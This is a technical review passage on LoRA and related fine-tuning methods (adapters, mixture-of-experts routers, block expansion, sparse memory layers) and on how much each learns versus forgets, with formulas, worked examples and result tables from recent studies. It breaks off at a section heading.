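A mask still lets some of the base weights change, whereas LoRA (low-rank adaptation) freezes all of them and trains a small correction to each matrix. Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021) proposed it in *LoRA* because separate fully fine-tuned copies of GPT-3, which has 175 billion weights, cost too much to deploy. On that model, LoRA could cut the number of trainable parameters by a factor of 10,000 and the memory needed for training by a factor of three. In tests on GPT-3 and three smaller models, mostly on short classification and text-generation tasks, it scored as well as or better than full fine-tuning.

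### The fixed matrix and the two thin ones

Take one weight matrix $W$, which turns an incoming vector $x$ of $d_{in}$ numbers into an outgoing vector of $d_{out}$ numbers. LoRA replaces it with

$$W'=W+\frac{\alpha}{r}\,BA$$

The pretrained weight matrix $W$ stays fixed during training. $A$ has $r$ rows and $d_{in}$ columns, and $B$ has $d_{out}$ rows and $r$ columns, so $BA$ has the same shape as $W$. The rank $r$ is usually between 8 and 64, and $\alpha$ is a scaling constant that the developer sets. $A$ compresses the input vector to $r$ numbers, and $B$ expands these into a correction, which the layer adds to $Wx$. After training, the developer can merge the adapter by adding the scaled product $BA$ to $W$, which leaves a model of the original shape and speed.

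A 4096 by 4096 matrix has 16,777,216 weights. At rank 16, $A$ and $B$ have 16 × 4,096 = 65,536 numbers each, so the adapter has 131,072 parameters, or 0.78% as many as the matrix. Adapting all seven attention and feed-forward matrices in every layer of Llama 2 7B at rank 16 takes about 40 million parameters. The number of parameters grows in proportion to the rank, so at rank 256 it is about 640 million, almost a tenth as many as the model has.

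Training starts with random numbers in $A$ and zeros in $B$. The product is then zero, and the model begins exactly where the base model stood. If $G$ is the gradient of the loss with respect to $W'$, the gradients for the two thin matrices are

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial B}=\frac{\alpha}{r}\,G A^\top\qquad\frac{\partial L}{\partial A}=\frac{\alpha}{r}\,B^\top G$$

While $B$ is zero, the gradient for $A$ is zero, so the first training step changes only $B$. If both matrices started at zero, training would never change either one.

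A low-rank adapter can change a layer's output on old inputs even though $W$ is frozen. As an invented example, take a rank-1 adapter with $A=(1,0,2)$, $B=(0.5,0,-1)^\top$ and a scale of 1. The input $(2,1,1)$ gives $Ax=4$, so the output shifts by $(2,0,-4)$. The input $(2,5,-1)$ gives $Ax=0$, so the output doesn't change. The adapter has no effect on an input only if that input is perpendicular to every row of $A$. In a layer with 4,096 inputs, a rank-16 adapter leaves a space of 4,080 dimensions untouched. This may not protect old tasks much, because text from old and new tasks shares vocabulary and grammar, and the new-task loss doesn't penalize $A$ for using the directions that old inputs use. The formula from Liu and colleagues applies here with $\Delta W=\frac{\alpha}{r}BA$, so forgetting grows with the size of the adapter's correction on old inputs.

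Models trained with LoRA do forget. *Internalizing Tool Knowledge in Small Language Models via QLoRA Fine-Tuning* (2026) describes two small models that learned to use software tools through QLoRA, a version of LoRA that stores the fixed weights in a compressed number format. It reports that Gemma 4 E4B kept about 80% of its original accuracy on multiple-choice knowledge tests, while Qwen3-4B kept only 61%.

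### Less learning and less forgetting

LoRA's early successes came on tasks that are easy for current models. Biderman, Portes and colleagues (2024) tested it on harder ones in *LoRA Learns Less and Forgets Less*, training Llama 2 7B on code and maths. For continued pretraining they used up to 20 billion tokens of raw Python files or maths web pages. For instruction tuning they used question-and-answer data, either 73 million tokens on programming or 103 million on maths. They compared full fine-tuning with LoRA at ranks 16, 64 and 256, and searched for the best learning rate for each method.

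HumanEval, a set of 164 Python problems, measured the new coding skill, and GSM8K measured the maths. Old abilities are the average accuracy on three tests of common sense and school science. After 20 billion tokens of continued pretraining, the scores were:

| Method | HumanEval, after code | Old abilities, after code | GSM8K, after maths | Old abilities, after maths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LoRA, rank 16 | 0.162 | 0.635 | 0.158 | 0.637 |
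| LoRA, rank 64 | 0.196 | 0.626 | 0.163 | 0.627 |
| LoRA, rank 256 | 0.224 | 0.617 | 0.202 | 0.616 |
| Full fine-tuning | 0.263 | 0.545 | 0.293 | 0.618 |

The paper's title describes its results for code. In maths, retention was nearly the same with a rank-256 addition as with full fine-tuning, although full fine-tuning learned far more. The maths pages contain many ordinary English sentences, so they were probably closer to what the model already knew.

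Some of LoRA's advantage in retaining old abilities after training on code comes from having learned less. Full fine-tuning scored 0.218 on HumanEval after only 4 billion tokens, about the same as LoRA's best score after 20 billion. At 4 billion tokens, full fine-tuning scored 0.599 on old abilities. Compared with that score, LoRA's lead in retention is 1.8 points instead of 7.2.

LoRA did much better in instruction tuning on code. Rank 256 reached 0.498 on HumanEval after four passes over the data, and full fine-tuning reached 0.497 after eight. LoRA scored 0.631 on old abilities at that point, against 0.446 for full fine-tuning. A lower learning rate might have reduced the forgetting in full fine-tuning, as Liu and colleagues argue. LoRA learned less at the usual low ranks. After four passes, it scored 0.358 on HumanEval at rank 16 and 0.417 at rank 64, compared with 0.470 for full fine-tuning.

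On the maths questions, full fine-tuning had the better trade-off. After two passes it scored 0.641 on GSM8K and 0.599 on old abilities. LoRA at rank 256 took four passes to reach 0.625 on GSM8K, and by then it had forgotten the same amount. Biderman and colleagues conclude that the better method depends on the domain.

They also fine-tuned the same model on TÜLU V2, the instruction mixture that Hui and colleagues used to test half fine-tuning. Even at rank 16, LoRA matched full fine-tuning's chat quality within the margin of error. LoRA needed four passes over the data to do its best, compared with two for full fine-tuning. In Hui and colleagues' main comparison, LoRA gained much less general ability than half fine-tuning, but those runs lasted only two passes, and longer ones might have narrowed the gap.

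In the code instruction runs, models trained with weight decay or attention dropout (which randomly disables parts of attention during training) learned and forgot about as much as they did with full fine-tuning alone. LoRA at rank 256 learned as much as full fine-tuning with or without these regularisers, and forgot less. Among 50 attempts at a coding problem, the LoRA models also produced more distinct solutions than the fully fine-tuned model, though fewer than the base model.

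Later results are mixed. *Low-Rank Adaptation Reduces Catastrophic Forgetting in Sequential Transformer Encoder Fine-Tuning* (2026) reports the same pattern for BERT on a sequence of language tasks. Average forgetting was 19.9% with full fine-tuning and 0.6% with LoRA, but full fine-tuning still had higher average final accuracy, at 64.5% against 59.5%. In *Collaborative Parameter Learning* (2026), however, LoRA forgot about as much as full fine-tuning when it learned as much. Qwen2.5-1.5B learned 168 new answers on one exam benchmark with either method, and lost 188 old ones with full fine-tuning and 176 with LoRA. On a set of medical questions, LoRA lost slightly more.

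### The rank of a full update

LoRA rests partly on the idea that fine-tuning needs only a low-rank change to the weights. To test this, Biderman and colleagues subtracted the base weights from the fully fine-tuned weights and applied a singular value decomposition to the difference, which expresses it as a sum of rank-1 matrices ordered from largest to smallest. They counted how many of these matrices were needed to account for 90% of its variance.

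Even after the shortest run of continued pretraining on code, the number of components needed to approximate the change in a weight matrix was 10 to 100 times the rank of a typical adapter, and it rose with more data. In one query matrix near the top of the model, approximating the change took about 2,000 of its 4,096 components, roughly as many as for the base matrix itself. The changes to feed-forward matrices had higher rank than those to attention matrices.

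The fact that full fine-tuning produces a high-rank update doesn't prove that the task requires one. Biderman and colleagues found that adding a little random noise to a matrix gives a similar spread of singular values, so part of the measured rank could be useless noise. They also point out that a low-rank solution might exist even if full fine-tuning doesn't find it. They measured the rank only for continued pretraining, where LoRA had fallen furthest behind.

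### Where LoRA keeps up

*LoRA Without Regret*, which John Schulman wrote with Thinking Machines Lab in September 2025, describes conditions under which LoRA learns as well as full fine-tuning. The company has a commercial interest in the answer because it launched Tinker, a managed fine-tuning service, in October 2025. According to eWeek's *Mira Murati’s AI Lab Releases Its First Product Called Tinker*, the service uses LoRA so that many training runs can share the same pool of chips, and the company planned to charge by usage.

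Thinking Machines Lab tested Llama 3 and Qwen3 models at ranks from 1 to 512, with a separate learning-rate search for each setting. Each supervised model made one pass over a dataset of instructions or worked reasoning. The lab measured loss instead of test scores. At high ranks, the loss fell along almost the same curve as with full fine-tuning. At lower ranks, it followed that curve at first and then decreased more slowly, with the slowdown starting earlier at smaller ranks. The company's explanation is that learning slows once the data exceeds the adapter's capacity.

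Matching full fine-tuning also required adapters on the feed-forward matrices. On Llama 3.1 8B, feed-forward adapters of rank 128 had about as many parameters as attention adapters of rank 256 (0.24 and 0.25 billion) but learned much better. Adding attention adapters as well brought no further benefit. This may be because, early in training, each layer's influence on the predictions depends on the gradients summed over its weights, and most of the weights are in the feed-forward matrices.

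On 10,000 reasoning examples, LoRA's loss also fell further behind full fine-tuning's as the batch size grew, and raising the rank didn't help. Thinking Machines Lab suspects this is because LoRA's product of two matrices is harder to optimise than a single matrix. Both methods reached their lowest loss with small batches, so the gap mostly matters to developers who want large batches for speed.

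LoRA needs a higher learning rate than full fine-tuning, although studies differ on how much higher:

| Study | Models | Best LoRA rate divided by best full rate |
|---|---|---|
| Biderman and colleagues | Llama 2 7B | 10 on code, 20 on maths |
| Thinking Machines Lab | 14 Llama and Qwen models | 9.8 |
| O'Neill and colleagues | 9 Llama and Qwen models | About 33 |

O'Neill and colleagues tested learning rates spaced by a factor of roughly three, so their estimate is only about one step away from tenfold. Thinking Machines Lab has no adequate theory for the ratio, but it does explain why the best rate hardly depends on the rank. The product $BA$ is a sum of $r$ terms, each a column of $B$ times a row of $A$. Dividing by $r$ turns the sum into an average, so the expected first update has the same size at any rank. Because $B$ starts at zero, LoRA also learns slowly at first and speeds up as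 $B$ grows. For runs of fewer than about 100 steps, the company suggests a rate about 15 times that of full fine-tuning.

Setting LoRA's learning rate at the usual ten times that of full fine-tuning does not always let LoRA match full fine-tuning. *Task Format as a Factor in Adaptation* (Alderete, Betageri and colleagues, 2026) trained models of 400 million weights to label prompts as safe or unsafe, using preset learning rates of 0.0002 for LoRA and 0.00002 for full fine-tuning. Full fine-tuning led by 2.1 points on an encoder, which reads in both directions, and by about 2.7 points on a matching decoder, which reads left to right as chat models do.

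They then ran the same search over six learning rates for both methods on the encoder. Each method did best at a quarter of its preset rate. In 15 new runs per method at those rates, LoRA scored 84.45% and full fine-tuning 84.07%, a tie by the margin the team had fixed in advance. On the validation data, LoRA had scored 3.4 points lower at its preset rate than at its best rate, while full fine-tuning had scored only 0.2 points lower.

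On the decoder, the gap closed without a new search when the models also had to write a one-sentence reason after the verdict. LoRA gained 4.0 points and tied at 82.7%. An empty sentence of the same length brought no gain, so the improvement came from the content of the reasons.

In O'Neill and colleagues' experiments, LoRA recovered a median of 98% of full fine-tuning's improvement in validation loss. The remaining gap shrank as models grew, from an average of 0.008 for models with 0.6 billion weights to 0.003 for those with 32 billion. Raising the rank helped up to about 64, but going to 128 doubled the size of the adapter and lowered the loss by less than 0.001 at best. On evaluations built with the customers who supplied the data, LoRA matched or beat full fine-tuning.

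Thinking Machines Lab measured only learning. In O'Neill and colleagues' tests, LoRA learned nearly as much as full fine-tuning, and instruction following declined about as much over repeated passes with either method.

### How much an adapter can store

A dataset's total loss over all its tokens during the first training pass is an upper limit on the bits a model needs to memorise it. Thinking Machines Lab puts the typical figure at about one bit per token. For capacity, it uses two bits per parameter, the low end of the range that Marek and colleagues cite.

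Tan, Du and Feng (2026), in *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize*, measured how much adapters can memorize by training them on sequences of 64 tokens drawn at random from a set of 2,048. Each token carries 11 bits, so a sequence carries 704. Random sequences have no patterns to learn, so if the adapted model can encode one in fewer than 704 bits, the adapter must have stored the difference.

On a base model of 2.2 million weights, full fine-tuning stored 3.95 bits per parameter. LoRA on all layers stored 3.40 at rank 16 and 2.39 at rank 1. Feed-forward adapters stored 3.06 bits and attention adapters of equal size stored 2.03, so the advantage of feed-forward layers holds even for data with no structure. Adapters stored as much on a randomly initialised model as on a pretrained one, once a single trainable number could rescale the random model's output scores.

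These figures account for some of Biderman and colleagues' results. Their 20 billion tokens of code amount to about 20 billion bits, far more than the 1.3 to 2.2 billion bits that a rank-256 adapter on Llama 2 7B can hold. The 103 million tokens of maths questions would just about fit into a rank-16 adapter and easily fit into a rank-64 one, which nearly matched full fine-tuning. But rank 64 fell short on the code instructions, which contain only 73 million tokens. Enough capacity is therefore necessary but doesn't guarantee a match, and Thinking Machines Lab says it can't yet predict exactly when LoRA will match full fine-tuning.

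The argument is strongest for reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts problems and training makes successful attempts more likely. The basic update from one attempt is

$$\text{update}=\nabla_\theta\log p_\theta(\text{answer})\times\text{advantage}$$

where the advantage is how much better the attempt scored than expected. The model could compute the gradient on the left without knowing its score, so the only new information about the task comes from the advantage, a single number. If each attempt is simply right or wrong, that is at most one bit. It is much less when the result is predictable. With a 1% chance of success, an attempt provides about 0.08 bits on average, and a model that never succeeds learns nothing.

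Thinking Machines Lab trained on about 10,000 maths problems with 32 attempts at each, which gives at most about 320,000 bits of information. A rank-1 adapter for Llama 3.1 8B has about 3 million parameters, which can store around 6 million bits. The rank-1 adapter reached the same peak accuracy as full fine-tuning on two sets of maths problems. In a larger run with Qwen3 8B, LoRA at different ranks and full fine-tuning progressed nearly identically.

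Tan and colleagues compared supervised and reinforcement learning by training the same adapter both ways on three-digit addition. At equal accuracy, the supervised adapter had stored about three times as much information specific to its examples. The researchers also planted secret numbers in some training answers. The adapter stored 92% of the bits of two-digit secrets with supervised training and none with reinforcement learning. During reinforcement learning, the model almost never guessed a secret, so it never received a reward for one.

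A change that takes few bits to describe may still not be expressible as a low-rank matrix product. *Rethinking RL for LLM Reasoning* (2026) offers some evidence that low-rank adapters can express the changes made by reinforcement learning. On two maths benchmarks, rank-32 adapters on the attention matrices, with under 0.5% of the base model's parameters, matched the accuracy of four models trained with reinforcement learning. But these adapters learned by copying the trained models' output distributions, which is easier than discovering the same behaviour from rewards. Thinking Machines Lab found attention-only adapters weaker than feed-forward ones in reinforcement learning too. The survey *Low-Rank Adaptation Redux for Large Models* (2026) cites an earlier experiment in which LoRA matched or slightly beat full fine-tuning when LLaMA 7B learned from human preferences.

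### Penalising the adapter's riskiest changes

Fine-tuning with LoRA still causes forgetting. To reduce it, LoRA can be combined with the curvature methods used for choosing weights. *Mitigating Forgetting in Low-Rank Adaptation* (Sliwa, Schneider and colleagues, 2025) does this with LaLoRA, named after the Laplace approximation, which uses the same second-order expansion of the old loss as the curvature formula.

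Before fine-tuning, the method runs a small sample of old-task data through the model with the new adapter attached. For each adapter weight $w_k$ it computes an importance score $D_k$, the diagonal Fisher information (squared gradients) from the previous section. Fine-tuning then minimises

$$L_{new}+\lambda\sum_k D_k\,(w_k-w_k^0)^2$$

where $w_k^0$ is the weight's starting value and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. Weights that matter little to the old tasks can move freely.

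In this simple version, the penalty applies only to $B$. The method measures importance at the starting weights, where $B$ is zero, so the gradient for every weight in $A$ is also zero. The scores for $B$ depend on the starting values of $A$, so they become less accurate as training changes $A$.

Sliwa and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3.2 3B on GSM8K at rank 16. They measured old abilities with the same three benchmarks as Biderman and colleagues. Most methods have a setting that trades retention against learning, and the table shows the values that favour each. Scores are averages over three runs.

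| Method | Old abilities | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|
| LoRA with no penalty | 60.9% | 24.8% |
| LaLoRA, favouring retention | 64.9% | 24.0% |
| LaLoRA, favouring learning | 63.5% | 25.3% |
| Equal penalty on all adapter weights, favouring retention | 65.7% | 18.4% |
| Equal penalty on all adapter weights, favouring learning | 63.3% | 24.8% |
| MIGU, favouring retention | 63.8% | 25.3% |

LaLoRA kept 4.0 points more of the old abilities than ordinary LoRA and scored 0.8 points lower on the new task, a difference within the variation between runs. The curvature scores contributed less than this suggests, because an equal penalty on every adapter weight, which needs no old data, kept 2.4 points more than ordinary LoRA without hurting GSM8K. MIGU, which updates only the weights tied to the largest layer outputs, did as well as LaLoRA's learning setting. The scores helped mainly when the penalty was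 strong, since a strong equal penalty greatly reduced new learning.

The importance scores came from the same three benchmarks that measured forgetting, which favoured LaLoRA somewhat. But scoring with just one of them, either the pronoun puzzles or the science questions, also reduced forgetting on the other two. One batch per benchmark was enough, and more elaborate estimates that included interactions between weights did not improve the results. Sliwa and colleagues suggest that developers of open models publish curvature estimates with the weights, so that people who fine-tune the models don't have to guess what the old data looked like.

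## Adding several modules: mixture-of-experts adapters, new blocks and memory layers

Training a single adapter on one task after another leaves the base weights unchanged, but each round overwrites what the adapter learned in the previous one. Giving every task its own adapter prevents this, because the earlier adapters stay frozen. The system must then choose the right adapter for each request, usually without the user naming the task.

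Summing all the adapters avoids the choice, but forgetting returns. *Latent-LoRA* (Rahimi Azghan, Gudur and colleagues, 2026) compared such methods on T5-Large, an older model with 770 million weights, using 15 language tasks in sequence. O-LoRA, which sums its adapters, ended with an average score of 27.9 and a forgetting score of 17.2, although no old adapter had changed.

### Several LoRA experts and a router

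In *LoRAMoE*, Dou, Zhou and colleagues (2023) trained a router to weight several adapters for each token. They had seen Llama 2 7B lose factual knowledge as they increased its instruction data. On a version of TriviaQA without questions that overlap the training data, the model scored 33.5 before fine-tuning, 21.6 after full fine-tuning on three million examples and 15.7 after ten million. A model fine-tuned on three million examples without factual questions, and then on factual questions alone, still scored only 13.7. Nearly all the facts came back in Zheng and colleagues' similar recovery test, but not here, so long instruction runs may destroy some knowledge as well as hide it.

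LoRAMoE changes only the feed-forward matrices. For each token, a layer does the following:

1. The fixed matrix $W_0$ multiplies the incoming vector $x$ as before.
2. The router, a small trainable matrix $W_g$, turns $x$ into one score per expert. A softmax then converts the scores into positive weights that add up to 1.
3. Each expert, which is a LoRA adapter with its own $A_i$ and $B_i$, computes a correction.
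4. The layer adds the weighted corrections to $W_0x$.

With $N$ experts, the output is

$$o=W_0x+\frac{\alpha}{r}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\omega_i(x)\,B_iA_i\,x\qquad \omega(x)=\text{softmax}(W_g\,x)$$

Suppose three experts propose the corrections (1, 0), (0, 2) and (−1, 1), the fixed output is (3, −1) and the scale is 1. Router scores of 2, 1 and 0 give weights of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09, and the layer's output is (3.58, −0.42). For another token with the same corrections but scores of 0, 1 and 2, the output would be (2.42, 0.15). Since the router's weights depend on the token, no single matrix can replace the experts, so a developer can't merge them into the base weights.

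Without further constraints, a few experts take over. An expert that gets large weights early in training improves faster, and the router then favours it even more. The usual remedy is a loss that penalises uneven use of the experts. Dou and colleagues modified it so that three of their six experts would specialise in factual questions and three in other tasks. Let $Q_{n,m}$ be the total weight that expert $n$ receives over the tokens of example $m$. They multiply it by $1+\delta$ if the expert's type matches the example's type and by $1-\delta$ if it doesn't, and call the result $Z_{n,m}$. The training loss is

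$$L_{total}=L+\beta\,\frac{\sigma^2(Z)}{\mu(Z)}$$

where $L$ is the ordinary loss, $\sigma^2$ is the variance, $\mu$ is the mean, and $\beta$ and $\delta$ are both 0.1.

The printed formula seems to have its multipliers reversed. For examples of equal length, the added term is smallest when all the $Z$ values are equal. Matching experts have a multiplier of 1.1 and the others 0.9, so equal $Z$ values give the matching experts 45% of the weight and the others 55%. Dou and colleagues describe the opposite effect, and their plots of router weights show factual questions going mainly to the factual experts. Either their code differs from the formula, or the ordinary loss was strong enough to produce the specialisation. The router needs the example types only during training.

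The main experiment used six experts of rank 4, which together have 0.57% as many parameters as the model. The training set had three million examples.

| Model | TriviaQA, all questions | TriviaQA, no overlap | NaturalQuestions, no overlap | School reading exam |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 52.2 | 33.5 | 7.8 | 30.5 |
| Full fine-tuning | 51.1 | 21.6 | 7.3 | 89.1 |
| One LoRA adapter | 47.8 | 33.4 | 11.6 | 78.8 |
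| LoRAMoE, no balancing loss | 55.3 | 38.5 | 13.4 | 84.5 |
| LoRAMoE with balancing loss | 58.1 | 35.4 | 12.0 | 90.0 |

LoRAMoE learned the reading task as well as full fine-tuning did and scored higher on the factual tests than the original model. Most of that gain probably came from practice in the answer format, because the training data included about 256,000 factual questions from the same benchmarks. Training on such questions alone raised the score on TriviaQA without overlap from 33.5 to 36.2.

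The single LoRA adapter also kept its TriviaQA score where there was no overlap. The experts had a clearer advantage in learning, which may come partly from their size, since six experts of rank 4 have as many parameters as one adapter of rank 24. The main comparison doesn't include an adapter of that size. The average over all tests rose from 55.8 with four experts to 58.2 with six, then fell to 56.6 with eight.

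The balancing loss raised the TriviaQA score only when the test included overlapping questions. Without them the score fell by 3.1 points, or about eight questions if this test has the 254 questions that Dou and colleagues list. The factual experts may have memorised some answers. The experiment also had only one round of training, on mixed data. A second round would have to train the same experts and router again, and they could lose what they had learned, like any other weights.

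### New blocks between frozen ones

Block expansion adds whole transformer layers. *LLaMA Pro* (2024) divided the 32 layers of Llama 2 7B into eight groups of four, inserted a copy of each group's top layer after the group, and trained only the eight new layers. The resulting model has 40 layers and 8.3 billion weights.

The new layers initially add nothing to the residual stream because their attention output matrix and feed-forward down matrix are set to zero. Like LoRA's $B$, these matrices still receive gradients. Zeroing the normalisation weights would also make the layers do nothing, but those weights would then have zero gradient and never train.

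The team trained the new layers on 80 billion tokens of Python code and maths text. The expanded model averaged 58.6 on five general tests, compared with 58.3 for the original model. On HumanEval, a set of Python problems, the score rose from 13.1 to 28.7. Code Llama 7B, which Meta made by further training Llama 2 on 500 billion tokens, scored 33.5 on HumanEval but only 46.7 on the general tests. In this comparison, block expansion preserved general ability better, but Code Llama became better at coding after training on about six times as much data.

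A separate experiment compares the methods on the same legal text. The general column averages the same five tests, and the law score measures how well the model recognises unfair contract terms.

| Method | General tests | Law test |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B before training | 58.3 | |
| Eight new blocks, interleaved | 56.7 | 75.1 |
| Eight new blocks at the top | 56.2 | 61.0 |
| Eight new blocks at the bottom | 29.4 | 0.8 |
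| Full fine-tuning | 55.0 | 70.6 |
| LoRA, rank 1,024 | 58.2 | 65.3 |

Interleaved blocks learned the most, and LoRA forgot the least. The expanded model lost 1.6 points on the general tests because of input drift, even though its original layers were frozen. The version with new blocks at the bottom probably collapsed because those blocks change the input of every frozen layer.

The rival methods may have performed below their best. The team lists one learning rate for this experiment, 0.0002. By O'Neill and colleagues' estimates, that is several times too high for full fine-tuning and five times too low for LoRA, though the much larger batches here may call for different rates.

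Fine-tuning all 40 layers on about a million instruction examples to make a chat version also changed the layers that had been frozen, so removing the new blocks would no longer restore Llama 2.

### Memory layers with sparse updates

A memory layer replaces a feed-forward block with a large table of slots, each holding a learned key vector and a learned value vector. For each token, the layer compares a query vector with the keys and returns a weighted sum of the values in the best-matching slots. In *Continual Learning via Sparse Memory Finetuning* (2025), Lin, Zettlemoyer and colleagues used a model of 1.3 billion weights with one memory layer of a million slots. Each of the layer's four heads read 32 slots per token.

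Training all the slots that a batch reads still causes forgetting, since some of them hold general knowledge such as grammar. Lin and colleagues therefore train only the slots that the new text reads unusually often. They borrow a formula from document search, called TF-IDF:

$$\text{score}(i)=\frac{c_i}{\sum_j c_j}\,\log\frac{|B|+1}{n_i+1}$$

Here $c_i$ counts how often the current batch reads slot $i$, $|B|$ is the number of background batches of ordinary web text, and $n_i$ is the number of those batches that read the slot. With 1,000 background batches, a slot that receives 4% of the current reads and is read in 999 background batches scores 0.00004. A slot that receives 0.5% of the current reads and is read in 9 background batches scores 0.023, nearly 600 times as much. The layer uses every slot it reads to compute its output, but fine-tuning changes only the values of the 500 highest-scoring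 slots.

In the main test, Lin and colleagues taught the models 1,000 facts from TriviaQA one at a time, each as a batch of paraphrases. Performance on NaturalQuestions, a separate dataset, fell by 89% with full fine-tuning, 71% with LoRA and 11% with sparse memory finetuning, which learned the new facts as well as the other two methods. They also varied the main settings of each method, and sparse memory finetuning had the best tradeoff between learning and forgetting.

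The test conditions were harsh for the other methods, because a batch made of one fact in many wordings is much narrower than ordinary fine-tuning data. With varied passages from Wikipedia articles, full fine-tuning and LoRA did much better, although they still forgot more than the sparse memory model. The optimizers also differed, since the sparse memory model trained with plain gradient descent and the others with AdamW. Switching the others to gradient descent reduced their forgetting but also their learning, and the best LoRA run then scored 0.58 on the new facts, against more than 0.7 for sparse memory.

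Lin and colleagues' model had its memory layer from pretraining, which ordinary models don't. Goyal, Kanchi and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Sparse Memory Finetuning*, replaced three feed-forward blocks of Qwen-2.5-0.5B with new memory layers. This damaged the model at once, and they had to train the new layers on general conversations before teaching it anything. The same four researchers, in Gupta, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Memory Finetuning as a Low-Forgetting Alternative to LoRA and Full Finetuning*, then compared replacing the blocks with adding memory beside them. The new task was a set of medical exam questions with four options:

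| Method | Medical exam | Perplexity on Wikipedia text (lower is better) | TriviaQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 34.4% | 13.1 | 25.6% |
| Memory replaces blocks | 35.4% | 16.6 | 17.9% |
| Memory added beside blocks | 36.9% | 12.7 | 25.2% |
| LoRA | 39.0% | 15.5 | 19.3% |
| Full fine-tuning | 39.8% | 18.9 | 16.3% |

The added memory forgot almost nothing, but it also learned less, gaining 2.5 points on the exam compared with LoRA's 4.6. Both memory rows choose slots with a new rule that compares each slot's share of the reads in the batch with its share in ordinary text. With Lin and colleagues' TF-IDF rule, the added memory gained only 0.2 points. Adding sparse memory after pretraining hasn't yet given the full advantage it has in a model pretrained with it.

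### Choosing an adapter when nobody names the task

One way to choose among separate adapters is to train a gate for each. GainLoRA does this and raised the average in the 15-task test from O-LoRA's 27.9 to 46.8. But training a new gate can disturb the old ones, so GainLoRA needs a second method to prevent this.

Rahimi Azghan and colleagues replace the gates with statistics. Their router averages the embeddings of the tokens in a request, using the model's frozen embedding table. After each task, it groups the averages of the training examples into clusters and fits a bell-shaped distribution around each cluster's centre. For a new request with average embedding $\phi$, it estimates the probability of each task $t$ as

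$$p(t\mid\phi)=\frac{p(\phi\mid t)}{\sum_{t'}p(\phi\mid t')}$$

and blends the adapters in those proportions. The average score was 48.6 and the forgetting score 0.01. Averaging discards word order, though, so the method relies on different tasks using different words. Two tasks that apply short, similar instructions to the same long articles could look almost identical.

*COLA* (Mandivarapu, 2025) tries every adapter on the request and uses the one with the lowest perplexity. To save space, it stores each adapter as a code of 50 numbers and rebuilds it with an autoencoder, a network that compresses and reconstructs its input. On a set of customer-service dialogues, GPT-2 with COLA identified what the user wanted 89.9% of the time, compared with 82.4% for replaying old data and 93.5% for training on all the tasks together. But its replies omitted or got wrong 32.6% of the required details,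 compared with 16.1% for replay. The autoencoder could also lose the ability to rebuild old adapters as it learns new ones.

*JumpLoRA* (Dragomir, Pintilie and colleagues, 2026) merges each adapter into the base weights after its round, which removes the need to choose among adapters. To limit the damage from merging, it makes each change sparse. Training is ordinary LoRA for the first fifth of the round. The method then sets a threshold, which continues to train, and gradually phases out every entry of $BA$ whose absolute value is below it. With a threshold of 0.2, for example, a row of changes (0.5, −0.02, 0.1, −0.4) becomes (0.5, 0, 0, −0.4).

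On a sequence of four text-classification tasks, JumpLoRA raised T5's final average accuracy from 62.6% with plain merged adapters to 71.6%, and cut the drop in accuracy on earlier tasks from 22.9 points to 11.9. ELLA, an earlier method that penalises changes to weights that previous tasks changed a lot, reached 78.2% by itself and 78.9% with JumpLoRA added.

Dragomir and colleagues attribute the gain to adapters changing different weights, but the overlap figures only partly support this. Without ELLA, the threshold removed 87.6% of the entries in the middle layer. If two adapters each keep a random share $p$ of the entries, their expected overlap (shared entries divided by all entries that either one keeps) is about $p/(2-p)$, or 0.066 here. The measured overlap was 0.065, so JumpLoRA alone reduced the number of updated weights without steering the adapters toward different ones. With ELLA,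 the measured overlap was 0.012, about half of what chance would give in that case. Even updates to different weights can interfere if old inputs activate them.

### Objections and replies

Routing errors can cancel much of the benefit of separate adapters. *LoRAWeaver* (D Souza, Jackson and colleagues, 2026) tested routers on Llama 2 7B with 48 adapters, one per task. Giving each request its own task's adapter produced an average score of 58.2. The best router, a trained retrieval model, scored 52.1. LoRAWeaver's own router, which compares the direction of each adapter's correction on the request with its average direction on that adapter's training examples, scored 50.2 without any training. On factual questions, the task's own adapter scored 44.5 and the best routers scored 51.5, so some apparent routing errors are improvements. *Effective LoRA Adapter Routing using Task Representations*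 (Dhasade, Kermarrec and colleagues, 2026) reports that its router matched the correct adapter's performance when the pool contained a suitable one, and that it worked with a pool of more than 1,500 adapters.

Requests that belong to no task are a bigger problem for retention. Rahimi Azghan and colleagues' router divides all its probability among the known tasks, and COLA always picks one of its adapters. An ordinary question therefore gets a specialist adapter even when the base model alone would answer it better. Adding the base model as a candidate would be a natural fix, but routing scores for the trained tasks don't measure how well that would work.

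Parameter growth is easiest to limit with adapters. Rahimi Azghan and colleagues take LoRA's two thin matrices from the strongest directions of the pretrained matrix, freeze them, and train only a small square matrix between them. At rank 16, each further task then adds 256 parameters per adapted matrix, whereas ordinary LoRA would add 131,072 for a 4096 by 4096 matrix. Block expansion has no similar way to limit growth. Repeating it for every new domain would add eight layers each time, all of which run on every token.

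How much a changed architecture matters depends on the design. LLaMA Pro adds ordinary Llama layers, so the usual fine-tuning methods work on it without modification. LoRAMoE needs its router at every feed-forward matrix, and added memory made Qwen-2.5-0.5B about 10% larger. JumpLoRA leaves the architecture unchanged but does not keep the base model fixed.

Training a separate adapter for each task can also mean learning each task from scratch, even when an earlier adapter would help. Mandivarapu started a second intent-recognition task from the first task's adapter and reached 95.0% accuracy, against 77.7% from a fresh start. Related adapters can sometimes replace one another. When D Souza and colleagues withheld each request's own adapter, LoRAWeaver's average fell only from 50.2 to 47.7. Merging adapters doesn't guarantee transfer either. In the four-task sequence, models with plain merged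 adapters learned new tasks 17.1 points less well than models trained separately. JumpLoRA reduced that gap to 8.1 points, and combining it with ELLA reduced it to 0.8.

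## Does restricting updates protect old abilities, or only slow new learning?

With the memory layers that Gupta and colleagues added, a small Qwen model forgot almost nothing, but it also learned less than it did with LoRA. The restriction may have kept the update away from whatever the old abilities depend on, or the model may have forgotten less because it changed less. Any method that changes a model less tends to reduce forgetting, including stopping a full fine-tuning run early.

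To show that a restriction protects old abilities, a study has to compare how much two methods forget when they have learned the new task equally well. Comparing points forgotten per point learned isn't enough, because for small updates the gain on the new task grows in proportion to the size of the update, while the damage to old abilities grows with its square. Halving every weight change loses half of the gain but avoids three quarters of the damage. If a method learns half as much as full fine-tuning and forgets a quarter as much, a smaller full update would have done the same.

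### An example with four weights

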